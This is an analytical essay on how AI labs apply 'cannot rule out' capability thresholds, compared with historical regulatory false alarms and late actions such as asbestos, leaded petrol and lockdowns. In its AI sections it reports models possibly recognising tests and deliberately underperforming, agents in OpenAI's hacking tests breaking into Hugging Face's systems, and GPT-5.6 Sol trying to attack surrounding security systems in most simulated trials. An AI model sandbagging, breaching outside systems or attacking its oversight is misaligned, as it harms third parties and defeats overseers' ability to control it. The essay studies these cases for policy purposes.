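AI adds $1.61 billion of harm a year if the public can use the model through the company's servers. This figure changes with how the company releases the model. If limiting access to vetted customers multiplies the risk by 0.3, the added harm falls to $483 million a year. If publishing the weights doubles the risk, it rises to $3.22 billion.

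A regulator could also start with the harm it would accept and work back to a capability threshold, as Koessler and colleagues suggest. If it would accept at most $1 billion of extra harm a year from public access, and the other figures stay the same, the threshold is a success rate of about 33 per cent for attackers using the model to spread through a network. Testers could check this on a simulated network.

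The result depends on its inputs, however. If each successful attack caused $2 million of harm instead of $5 million, the extra harm would be $644 million and the same model would pass. In their own calculations, Anterola and colleagues used illustrative values for the number of attempts, the chances of success, the division of harm among types of attack and the release multipliers, all of which are still guesses. They also assumed that AI does not increase the harm from each successful attack.

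The calculation's best-supported input is an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, but the 90 per cent confidence interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. An extra $1.61 billion would be too small to detect in that total, so damage statistics could not show whether the calculation was right. An annual total also isn't directly comparable to California's $1 billion figure, which applies to a single incident.

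Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to propose a number for biological weapons. For automated research, they abandoned expected harm and proposed measuring progress, establishing its usual trend and checking whether a new model departs from that trend. They believe this would cover all three companies' wording. Their cyber figures are not ready to be used to decide whether a company may release a model, but anyone who disagrees with a threshold can at least see which input to dispute.

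### Measuring an ability that a model may not show

An AI model can become more capable after its tests are finished, because users give it new tools, more time to work or further training. Benzene does not become more toxic when somebody finds a better way to use it, and 10 parts per million is the same concentration in every factory. Regulators measure chemicals in doses and epidemics in cases, but these measures are also disputed. Pathologists disagreed about rat tumours, and the number of confirmed cases depends on how many people get tested.

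A test also gives better evidence of ability than of inability. If a model breaks into a simulated network, testers know it has that ability. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor instructions or too few attempts. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task 2 per cent of the time. Testers who try 30 times have a 55 per cent chance of seeing no success, while an attacker who tries 100 times has an 87 per cent chance of at least one. Google therefore tries to test models with the tools and computing power that outsiders might use, and accepts that some outsiders may put more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than its own testers do.

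Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) says its assessment is limited partly because models may have stronger hidden abilities, and may notice tests more often, than the company believes. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses whether the model deliberately underperformed in tests concerning weapons. A chemical cannot change its behaviour because it is being tested, although a company that sells one can choose which studies to run.

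Dangerous capabilities become harder to rule out as models improve. If a model fails at simple parts of a task, testers can be fairly sure that it cannot do the whole task. Once it passes the simple tests, they need longer and more realistic ones, which take more time to build and are harder to score. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Anthropic (2026) had already acknowledged in February that ruling out an earlier research threshold required more subjective judgements than it would like.

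If a model may be performing below its full ability on tests, OpenAI plans to use methods that draw out that ability or to assume a cautious upper limit on it. Setting that limit requires estimating how much ability the tests missed, which cannot be done from the test scores alone.

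## What AI companies did when the tests were inconclusive

When Anthropic was preparing to release its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025, its tests were inconclusive about whether the model needed a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Its policy at the time required them for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. In one trial, participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those who could use Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. Someone with a better plan is still far from having a weapon, and Anthropic said it had not established that the model crossed the threshold. It activated the safeguards anyway because, unlike with earlier models, it could not clearly rule this out.

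The decision was easier because Anthropic could add the safeguards and still release the model. It strengthened its security against theft of the model's weights and added filters that blocked a narrow range of questions about weapons, so most customers would notice no difference. Under the formula that weighs a precaution's burden against the expected harm, even a low probability of harm justifies a burden this small. On the same day, Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, without ASL-3 because it thought its tests could rule out the danger in that model.

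It is hard to tell whether the alarm over Opus 4 was false. If no customer makes a weapon with the model's help, the model may have been harmless or the filters may have worked. The filters were less dependable than Anthropic had believed. In August 2026 the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of them, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low".

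OpenAI took a similar step that summer. In June 2025, as its models approached the High level for biology, it announced stronger safeguards and wider testing, which gave it time to build the safeguards before any model needed them. In July it launched ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. OpenAI treated the system as High, though it conceded that it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

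### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents (models that use software tools to work through a task on their own). The agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI already had safeguards for the versions of its models that customers used. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says later tests indicate that those safeguards would have prevented the break-in.

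OpenAI's monitoring also had a gap. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had focused on training runs and internal use of its best models, which it considered the riskiest work, and had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. It seems to have underestimated what a model could do during a test, although its August posts describe only the gap in coverage.

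OpenAI's thresholds may have contributed to this missed harm. The company had rated its best model at the time, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High for hacking. That rating restricts a model's release but not its development, so the policy addressed what customers might do with the model more than what the model might do in OpenAI's own research.

### Astra

In early August, OpenAI was still developing Astra, a more capable model that was not involved in the break-in. Over a few days of testing, Astra's coding and hacking results showed a large advance. On the evening of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from these results and from expert assessments that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It announced this the next day, calling the evaluations preliminary.

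OpenAI's framework requires a halt when a model is Critical. For Astra, which might have been Critical, the company paused only the work that did not meet stricter security requirements, continued the rest, and arranged for government agencies and safety organisations to test the model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading AI company slowing work on a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

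On 18 August, OpenAI reported that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, that its largest planned training run was on hold, and that extra monitoring used roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it covered. Not all of this disruption came from acting on uncertain evidence about Astra. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, and would presumably have tightened its security whatever Astra's scores had been.

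By 1 September OpenAI had enough evidence to say that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold. Astra scored 100 per cent on a public test of attacks on known software flaws. Because that test was too easy and Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tried Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system, where it again found unknown flaws and turned them into working attacks.

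This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability, much stronger than anything Anthropic had on Opus 4. It is less clear whether the evidence meets the threshold as worded. One way to meet the threshold is to attack "many" hardened critical systems without human help, and OpenAI's announcement describes one browser and one operating system. Outsiders have to trust OpenAI's judgement that the ability extends further, though that judgement went against the company's interest in a quick release.

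Once OpenAI had accepted that Astra was dangerous, it was still uncertain how well the safeguards worked. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the model's refusals were the only safeguard, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59 per cent. The real figure should be lower because OpenAI also uses filters outside the model and investigates suspicious accounts, but the company has to show that these safeguards work together.

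OpenAI also set up tests inspired by the break-in, to see whether a model given a very hard task would attack the surrounding security systems. Without the safeguards in customers' versions, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of the tests that simulated the original conditions. Astra never tried. That is a large improvement, but it leaves some doubt. If there had been 100 such tests, for instance, seeing no attempts would still be consistent with a true rate of up to 3 per cent. Astra might also have recognised the tests and behaved better than it would elsewhere.

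OpenAI judged that the safeguards reduced the risk enough for a release. It restarted the large training run on 28 August, four days before announcing that Astra was Critical. It planned to give the most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers first (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026), and then to more people who defend computer systems. It warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive work. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI sees sales for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue, so the company had a commercial reason to find the safeguards adequate.

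The finding on 1 September supports the decision of 7 August. If OpenAI had waited for firm evidence, it would have kept working with Astra for another 25 days under security rules it no longer trusted. But one confirmed alarm is little evidence of how often the same standard would produce false alarms.

### A factor of 1.97

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is harder to judge than a threshold for hacking, because no single test can show whether AI has doubled the pace of progress.

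In February 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* agrees with this conclusion but finds that Anthropic's evidence did not establish it. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone. It agreed because of its own later tests and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated research in an important field. The lack of reports is some evidence when many outsiders are using a model, but it would be very weak evidence for a model that only its developer can use.

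The tests were also becoming too easy for the newest models. METR estimates how long a task, timed by how long it takes a skilled person, a model can complete half the time. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, tested in March 2026, the estimate was at least 16 hours, with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which covered models up to 15 July, again rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence because models had become too capable for its best tests.

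Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The private version of the report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes its central estimate as just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had access to the private version, calculated that one of its indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

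METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either. If the errors in the estimate follow a bell curve centred on 1.97, with a standard error of 0.3, there is about a 46 per cent chance that the true factor is 2 or more. Anthropic would have put the chance lower because it suspected that the estimate was too high. The threshold is therefore unmet if the standard is "more likely than not", but comfortably met if the standard is "cannot rule out". Anthropic had used "cannot rule out" for biological weapons in 2025. In its August report on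 automated research, it used something closer to "more likely than not", and so concluded that a factor of almost 2 had not yet reached the threshold.

METR then looked at the months after July. Most of its team concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The range around that figure was wide, as Brinsa and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, report:

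| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same scores, other ways of analysing them | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Other companies' models included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement of most of the team | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them |

A relatively slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 may also have made the later increase look bigger than it was. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change. It subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration in October, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025.

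In informal polls, Anthropic's staff gave a much higher number, saying on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the two figures are compatible. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal view and had not seen the redacted evidence.

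Cotra notes that better models come from both better methods and more computation. If computation grows no faster than before, methods must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Developing new methods takes both researchers' work and computation for experiments. In her simple model, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of the work, so doubling or tripling the rate takes four to nine times as much work. She raises this to about 10 because the easiest discoveries run out sooner. Cotra concludes that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Her result depends heavily on the assumed square root, and people often misjudge their own speed, so the agreement between 10 and 12 may be partly luck.

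### Why Anthropic relied on a forecast

Anthropic changed its public position within about two weeks, in documents for a planned sale of shares. By Zinner's account, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the American securities regulator on 26 October, warned that the company might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes an amendment of 2 November saying that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its threshold. In the amendment, Anthropic also admitted that it had previously recognised an acceleration only after it had happened.

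In a second amendment, on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The day before, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. Both statements can be true because the amendment concerned the direction of the company's research, not a single model.

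Anthropic explained that much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators, which show a change only after a delay. Benchmark scores, for example, measure a finished model and reflect research from months earlier. Suppose a company's research becomes twice as fast on 1 January. If it finishes a model every four months, and analysts need three models to tell a new trend from one lucky result, they cannot confirm the change until the end of December. By then, the company has made progress that would have taken two years at the old rate. A health authority that counts confirmed cases has the same problem.

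Estimates of the speed-up at Anthropic rose as newer data arrived. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a speed-up of at least 1.5 from the company's document on Claude Opus 5.5, about 1.7 from its later document on a smaller model, and about 1.9 from METR's analysis once it included unreleased models. Someone looking only at released models could still argue that there had been one jump and no lasting change in pace.

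A forecast avoids the delay, but nobody can check it against the facts until the models exist. Until then, outsiders can only examine the reasoning behind it, and they would need the data to do that. METR says Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, and Zinner lists forecasts for future models among the missing material. The November filing doesn't specify which models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other companies how to go faster.

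That concern is real, since publishing the details could speed up the research the threshold is meant to track. But well-informed people have forecast this badly before. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Anthropic could give METR a dated, numerical forecast and let METR publish how it turned out. This would reveal little to competitors, and after two or three rounds everyone would know how much weight to give the company's expectations.

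Declaring the threshold met on a forecast required little of Anthropic, which also limits how much the declaration proves. A company selling shares has legal reasons to warn investors about anything that might go wrong, and Anthropic's policy does not require a pause at this threshold. In the filing, Anthropic said only that it was evaluating the implications and would report further. OpenAI, by contrast, had delayed important research over Astra while it was still unsure.

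### What "cannot rule out" asks of a test

Anthropic and OpenAI applied the standard that the EU's food safety authority used for titanium dioxide in food. Under this standard, protective measures apply when evidence is lacking, which is its main appeal when tests are weak.

How much a failed test proves depends on how good the test is and on how likely the ability was beforehand. Let p be the probability, before testing, that a model has a dangerous ability, and let s be the chance that the test reveals the ability if it exists. If the test finds nothing, the remaining probability is p(1 − s)/(1 − ps). This gives:

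| Chance that the test reveals the ability | 2% before testing | 20% before testing | 50% before testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.1% | 1.2% | 4.8% |
| 80% | 0.4% | 4.8% | 17% |
| 50% | 1.0% | 11% | 33% |

Suppose a company considers a dangerous ability ruled out when the probability that a model has it is below 5 per cent. For an early, weak model, even a poor test is enough. But if a model has a 20 per cent chance of having the ability, and a test that detects it half the time finds nothing, an 11 per cent chance remains and the company must add safeguards. A rule that required safeguards only after a test found the ability would leave the public exposed to that risk.

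As models improve, companies move to the right in the table, because each new model is more likely, even before testing, to be dangerous. They also move down, because the old tests become too easy and new ones are hard to build. Eventually the standard covers almost every model, whether or not it is dangerous. This may not matter much for measures like those of 2025, since filters and better security can become normal for every large model. But at OpenAI's Critical level, a strict reading would stop development until somebody wrote a better test.

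The phrase also sets no probability threshold. Nobody can rule anything out completely, so a company that demanded certainty would have to treat every model as dangerous, while a less careful one could call a 15 per cent chance "ruled out". The company that built the model usually makes this judgement. If it applied the standard honestly, it would have a good reason to pay for better tests, just as a European chemical maker does when a longer study would let it use a smaller safety factor. It loses that reason if it can decide that a weak test is good enough.

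Both companies had some positive evidence of risk, beyond a failure to prove safety. Anthropic had a trial in which people using Opus 4 wrote much better plans, and OpenAI had a sharp rise in Astra's scores and expert opinion. The EU's General Court similarly does not let authorities act on a purely hypothetical risk. A policy could require one positive sign of this kind before any expensive measure, so that weak tests alone could not trigger a pause. It could also make the pause provisional and set a date for a firmer finding. OpenAI reached a firmer finding on Astra in 25 days, whereas Anthropic set no date in its ASL-3 decision for determining whether Opus 4 had needed the safeguards.

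## Whether regulators err more by acting late or by false alarms

A standard such as "cannot rule out" leads to more false alarms but fewer missed harms. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends partly on how often regulators have made each mistake in the past and how much damage each did.

The best-known history of late action is *Late lessons from early warnings*, which the European Environment Agency published in two volumes, in 2001 and 2013. The 14 case studies in the first volume examine when a credible warning first appeared, what regulators did about it and what the consequences were.

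### Asbestos

In 1898 a British factory inspector, Lucy Deane, reported that asbestos dust particles were sharp and jagged and that breathing the dust was harmful. By 1918 insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers. A British government study in 1930 found that 66 per cent of those who had worked with asbestos for at least 20 years had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. Britain introduced dust controls the next year, but they covered only part of the manufacturing process, and inspectors had brought only two prosecutions under them by 1968.

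Evidence that asbestos causes cancer came later. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that workers exposed for 20 years had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. In 1960 doctors in South Africa described 47 patients with mesothelioma, a rare cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. All but two had been exposed to asbestos, some as children playing on waste dumps. By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos was the cause, but Britain did not adopt a full ban until 1998.

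By then asbestos was killing about 3,000 people a year in Britain, and researchers expected 250,000 to 400,000 asbestos cancers in western Europe over the next 35 years. A Dutch study estimated that the Netherlands would have 52,600 victims between 1969 and 2030. A ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared about 34,000 of them and saved 41 billion guilders in building and compensation costs. Asbestos also prevented some deaths by fireproofing buildings and improving brakes, but substitutes for most uses were available by the 1970s.

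The long delay between exposure and illness made it easy to put off a decision. Mesothelioma appears about 40 years after first exposure, so manufacturers could reply that sick workers had been exposed in the dustier factories of the past. A lower evidence threshold might have saved many lives in the first half of the century. After 1964 it would have made little difference, because the evidence already met almost any threshold and governments still did not act. The agency's preface suggests that lack of political will mattered more in these histories than lack of trusted information.

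### Leaded petrol

Leaded petrol is a better test of thresholds because the early evidence was thin. In *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, a chapter of the 2013 volume, Needleman and Gee date the first warning to 1922, when a chemistry professor told the United States Public Health Service that lead from exhausts would hang over busy streets. General Motors' chief chemist replied that the average street would probably have too little lead to detect, though he admitted nobody had done any experiments. In 1924, at least 11 workers died of lead poisoning at the three sites that made or tested the additive.

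The US Surgeon General called a conference on leaded petrol in May 1925. It lasted less than seven hours and dealt largely with the burden of proof. Several doctors wanted the makers to show that the additive was safe before selling it. The industry answered that nobody had shown any harm to the public. A committee of scientists then spent seven months studying 252 drivers, garage workers and factory workers, and found "no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded petrol. But it warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease, and insisted that the research continue.

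The Public Health Service never did that research. For the next 40 years, General Motors and the additive's manufacturer paid for all the studies of it. Governments in America and Europe began to phase out leaded petrol only in the 1970s and 1980s. The Nation (2000) estimates that about 68 million young American children had toxic exposures to lead from petrol between 1927 and 1987. Most never became obviously ill, but scientists now link even low exposure to weaker mental ability and shorter attention spans, and know of no safe level.

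The committee's decision in 1926 was defensible given what it knew. The most harmful mistake was treating that provisional answer as permanent. The committee's members had considered recommending a continued search for alternatives, such as petrol blended with alcohol, but left this out of the final report.

### Locking down a week earlier

In a pandemic, a week's delay can matter as much as a delay of decades in regulating asbestos. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* describes the response of the UK's four governments as "too little, too late". The inquiry concluded that the lockdown of 23 March 2020 should have begun a week earlier, and that this would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July.

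In *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, Knock and colleagues used a model to estimate that locking down a week earlier could have cut first-wave deaths from 48,600 to 25,600, with an interval from 15,900 to 38,400. An earlier lockdown could therefore have saved anywhere from about 10,000 to 33,000 lives. Locking down a week later would have raised the toll to 132,800.

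In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics in Britain, told the inquiry that its executive summary overstated the certainty of this result by saying that modelling had "established" it. The regulator also found that the modelled scenario began both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier, so the 23,000 deaths are the estimated effect of delaying both. Connah, the inquiry's secretary, accepted in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that "established" was too definitive, but said that the inquiry had relied on all its evidence and stood by its conclusion.

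A more basic objection is that the fall in infections attributed to the lockdown in the model may have begun earlier. Wood and Wit (2021), in *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?*, rebuilt an early version of the model. Knock and colleagues had allowed the trend in transmission to change only at 12 chosen dates, mostly dates of government announcements. When Wood and Wit instead estimated from the data when the trend changed, they found that infections were probably in substantial decline some days before the lockdown. They concluded that the model gives no sound basis for saying how many people would have died if the lockdown had begun at a different time.

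This is a strong objection to the estimate and to the claim that only a lockdown could have made infections fall, but a weaker one to acting earlier. If voluntary measures were enough to reduce infections, introducing them a week sooner would also have saved lives, possibly with much less disruption. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* reports a second model, in which taking all the measures a week earlier prevents about 34,000 deaths and cuts the time needed in lockdown from 69 days to 35. Some of the deaths counted as prevented in either estimate might only have been postponed, since Knock and colleagues note that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave.

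Other critics think the whole response cost too much. In *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (2024), Wood and colleagues put the years of life that the measures could have saved in Britain at 3 million at most, and their cost at a conservative £1 trillion. That is about £333,000 per year of life, more than ten times the limit that the health service's advisers normally apply to treatments. But Wood and colleagues acknowledge that some of the damage would have happened under any response, because frightened people stay at home without being told to.

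*Johnson's contribution to the Discussion of 'Statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response'* (2025) replies that lockdowns can save lives even when infections would have fallen anyway. In early 2021 deaths fell by 28 per cent a week under lockdown, and 33,773 people died in the 100 days after the peak. If deaths had fallen by only 10 per cent a week, about 65,100 would have died. Johnson uses the 10 per cent rate as an illustration, since nobody knows how fast deaths would have fallen without lockdown.

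### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The agency's 2001 volume contained no examples of false alarms. Its editors had asked industry representatives for examples but judged none of them strong enough. To fill this gap, the 2013 volume included a review by Hansen and Tickner, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They searched books, articles and websites, interviewed experts, including some from industry and think tanks, and collected 88 cases that someone had called an overreaction.

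They accepted a case as a "regulatory false positive" only if it passed two tests. A government must have taken regulatory action against a suspected risk, and later evidence must have shown with "high confidence", meaning at least 67 per cent, that the activity did not pose that risk. Their table sorts the cases as follows:

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
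| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No government regulated it | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would raise another | 6 | Nitrites in bacon |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The four false positives were saccharin, the 1976 swine influenza vaccination, limits on irradiating food to kill germs, and an American decision to plant extra maize in 1971 in case a crop disease returned. The United States required a cancer warning on saccharin, an artificial sweetener, from 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later found that the mechanism behind this doesn't seem to operate in people. Hansen and Tickner think the warning was reasonable at the time.

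Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with missed harms, and that fear of them is misplaced. Their review shows that many famous complaints about overregulation are wrong or unproven. It cannot show that false alarms are rare, because it began with a list of complaints and did not look at all the precautions that governments have taken. Hansen and Tickner also did not search for missed harms in the same way, so they had no comparable count to set against the four false alarms they found.

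The definition also excludes excessive responses to small dangers, and it might exclude German officials' 2011 warning against Spanish cucumbers, because a public statement is not a regulation. Acid rain is in the "real" group because it harmed some sensitive mountain forests, although the American research programme that found this damage also found that most forests were not known to be affected. The 32 undecided cases could change the result too. If 16 of them proved harmless, and governments had regulated all 16, there would be 20 false positives instead of four.

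*Regulatory False Positives* (Cox, 2007) raised a further objection to the original version of the review, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). Cox says that Hansen and colleagues counted risks as real on inadequate grounds, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values, or disputed statistical associations as proof of a cause. If so, some of the risks they classed as real may be false alarms. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently, and published their criteria so that others could repeat the classification.

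### The swine influenza vaccination of 1976

In January 1976 a new strain of influenza infected soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Twelve fell ill, and one died after a forced march. The strain resembled the 1918 virus, which had killed 40 to 50 million people. As far as anyone knew, a major epidemic had followed every new strain, and some scientists believed that epidemics came every 11 years, with the next due in 1977.

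In March, most of the government's vaccine advisers wanted to vaccinate the whole population before the next winter. One suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus reappeared. The director of the Center for Disease Control and a few others discussed this during a break and rejected it because distributing the vaccine would take too long once an epidemic had begun. After consulting leading experts, who voted unanimously for vaccination, President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million.

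Two later findings might have led officials to reconsider. British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, four of whom developed only minor symptoms, and a study of monkeys also suggested a mild disease. The programme went ahead and vaccinated about 40 million of some 200 million Americans.

Swine influenza did not reappear anywhere that winter, but doctors began to report Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, in people who had been vaccinated. By mid-December the government knew of 107 cases, six of them fatal, and it suspended the programme. The rate was one case per 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, or 200 to 400 cases among 40 million, compared with fewer than one in a million among unvaccinated people. Later surveillance found more than 500 vaccinated people with the syndrome, some of whom would have developed it anyway.

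Federal and local authorities spent about $124 million on the vaccination. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, and settling them probably cost another $100 million. The influenza pandemic of 1968 killed about 33,000 Americans and cost $3.9 billion. If the vaccine could have prevented half of a similar loss, then under the break-even formula the programme would have been justified if the probability of an epidemic was above about 11 per cent. Experts who believed that new strains always spread would have estimated a much higher probability.

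The evidence threshold was not obviously too low. The rule for action was weaker, because it did not require officials to check whether the virus had returned before vaccinating millions of healthy people. Storing the vaccine until the virus returned would have cost almost as much initially and risked a slow start in an epidemic, but it would have avoided paralysing people when no epidemic came.

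### The influenza pandemic of 2009

In April 2009 another new flu strain of swine origin spread from Mexico and the United States. WHO declared an international emergency that month and a pandemic on 11 June. Governments ordered large amounts of vaccine, but most cases were mild, and WHO counted only about 18,500 laboratory-confirmed deaths. France ordered 94 million doses but vaccinated fewer than six million people.

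Critics accused WHO of overreacting to the 2009 H1N1 flu pandemic. In June 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe said the response had wasted public money and caused unjustified fear. The *British Medical Journal* reported that some experts who had helped write WHO's earlier pandemic guidance had also been paid by drug companies. Some critics suspected that WHO had removed a reference to enormous numbers of deaths from its description of a pandemic so that it could declare one.

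WHO appointed an independent review committee under Harvey Fineberg, who had co-written the standard account of the 1976 programme. In 2011 the committee reported that it had found no evidence that commercial interests influenced WHO's decisions. But it criticised WHO for keeping the names of its Emergency Committee members secret, and for having no consistent way to describe a pandemic's severity. WHO's alert levels rose as the virus spread, regardless of how severe it was. The committee's most worrying conclusion was that the world was ill-prepared for a severe pandemic.

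Later research made the alarm look less exaggerated. In 2012 Dawood and colleagues estimated that the 2009 H1N1 virus had killed about 280,000 people in its first year, with a range from 150,000 to 575,000. The central estimate was roughly 15 times the number of confirmed deaths. Seasonal influenza kills 250,000 to 500,000 people in an ordinary year, most of them elderly, whereas about 80 per cent of those who died in the pandemic were under 65. The response also did harm, because one of the vaccines, Pandemrix, raised the risk of narcolepsy, a lasting sleep disorder, especially in children and teenagers.

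Under Hansen and Tickner's definition, the response to the 2009 swine flu pandemic would not be a false positive, because the virus was dangerous. French taxpayers, who paid for vaccine, might reasonably disagree. WHO was right that the virus would spread everywhere, but some governments had bought vaccine in preparation for a much deadlier disease.

### Why the two mistakes leave different traces

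Missed harms are easier to find afterwards than false alarms. Suppose regulators assess 1,000 products, of which 100 are harmful. They ban 200 products, including 60 of the harmful ones, so 40 harmful products stay on sale. People fall ill, and historians eventually identify all 40. The regulators have also banned 140 harmless products, but few scientists keep studying a product after it is banned. If later research clears one in 20 of these harmless products, historians will count 40 missed harms and seven false alarms, although there were actually 140 false alarms.

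The 60 correct bans are just as hard to see. Nobody falls ill, so a successful precaution can look like an unnecessary one.

The choice of cases adds to the problem. The agency chose well-known hazards whose effects scientists already understood, and says most of its authors had taken part in the events they describe. One, for example, had discovered the hole in the ozone layer. Public inquiries may have a similar bias. Collateral Global's *Analysis of UK Covid Inquiry*, an open letter from academics, complains that bereaved families' petitions led to the inquiry, while people harmed by the restrictions had little chance to petition. The group is critical of lockdowns, but its point about who gets heard is fair.

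The harm from acting late is also easier to count than the harm from false alarms. Doctors can identify people who died of mesothelioma, but if a false alarm delays by three years a medicine that would save 10,000 lives a year, nobody can tell which 30,000 people died because of the delay. Even for food irradiation, which Hansen and Tickner accept as a false positive, there is no complete estimate of the harm from the false alarm, though American officials once calculated that irradiating a tenth of the country's poultry would save up to $50 million a year.

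The surviving evidence is therefore a poor guide to which mistake is more common, but a better guide to which does more damage. None of the four accepted false positives did nearly as much damage as asbestos or lead, and the unseen damage from false alarms would have to be enormous to close that gap. The most damaging missed harms have involved products that spread widely and took decades to make people ill. The comparison is much closer for a fast emergency with a very expensive response, such as a lockdown.

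### When the precaution is the danger

Jonathan Wiener, an American legal scholar, has long argued that regulators should compare the risk they reduce with the risks they create. Nitrites in cured meat are a simple case. They prevent botulism, an often fatal kind of food poisoning, but in the 1970s scientists found that nitrites can also form cancer-causing chemicals in the body. American officials decided against a ban and instead required producers to use less nitrite and add vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the harmful reaction. Nitrite left in the meat eventually fell to about a fifth of its former level, with no loss of protection against botulism.

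Hansen and Tickner treat trade-offs between risks as a matter of smart risk management and don't count them as false positives. That is reasonable when regulators notice in time that a precaution creates a second risk. But a precaution that kills more people than it saves is a mistake even if the original danger was real, and their count omits such mistakes.

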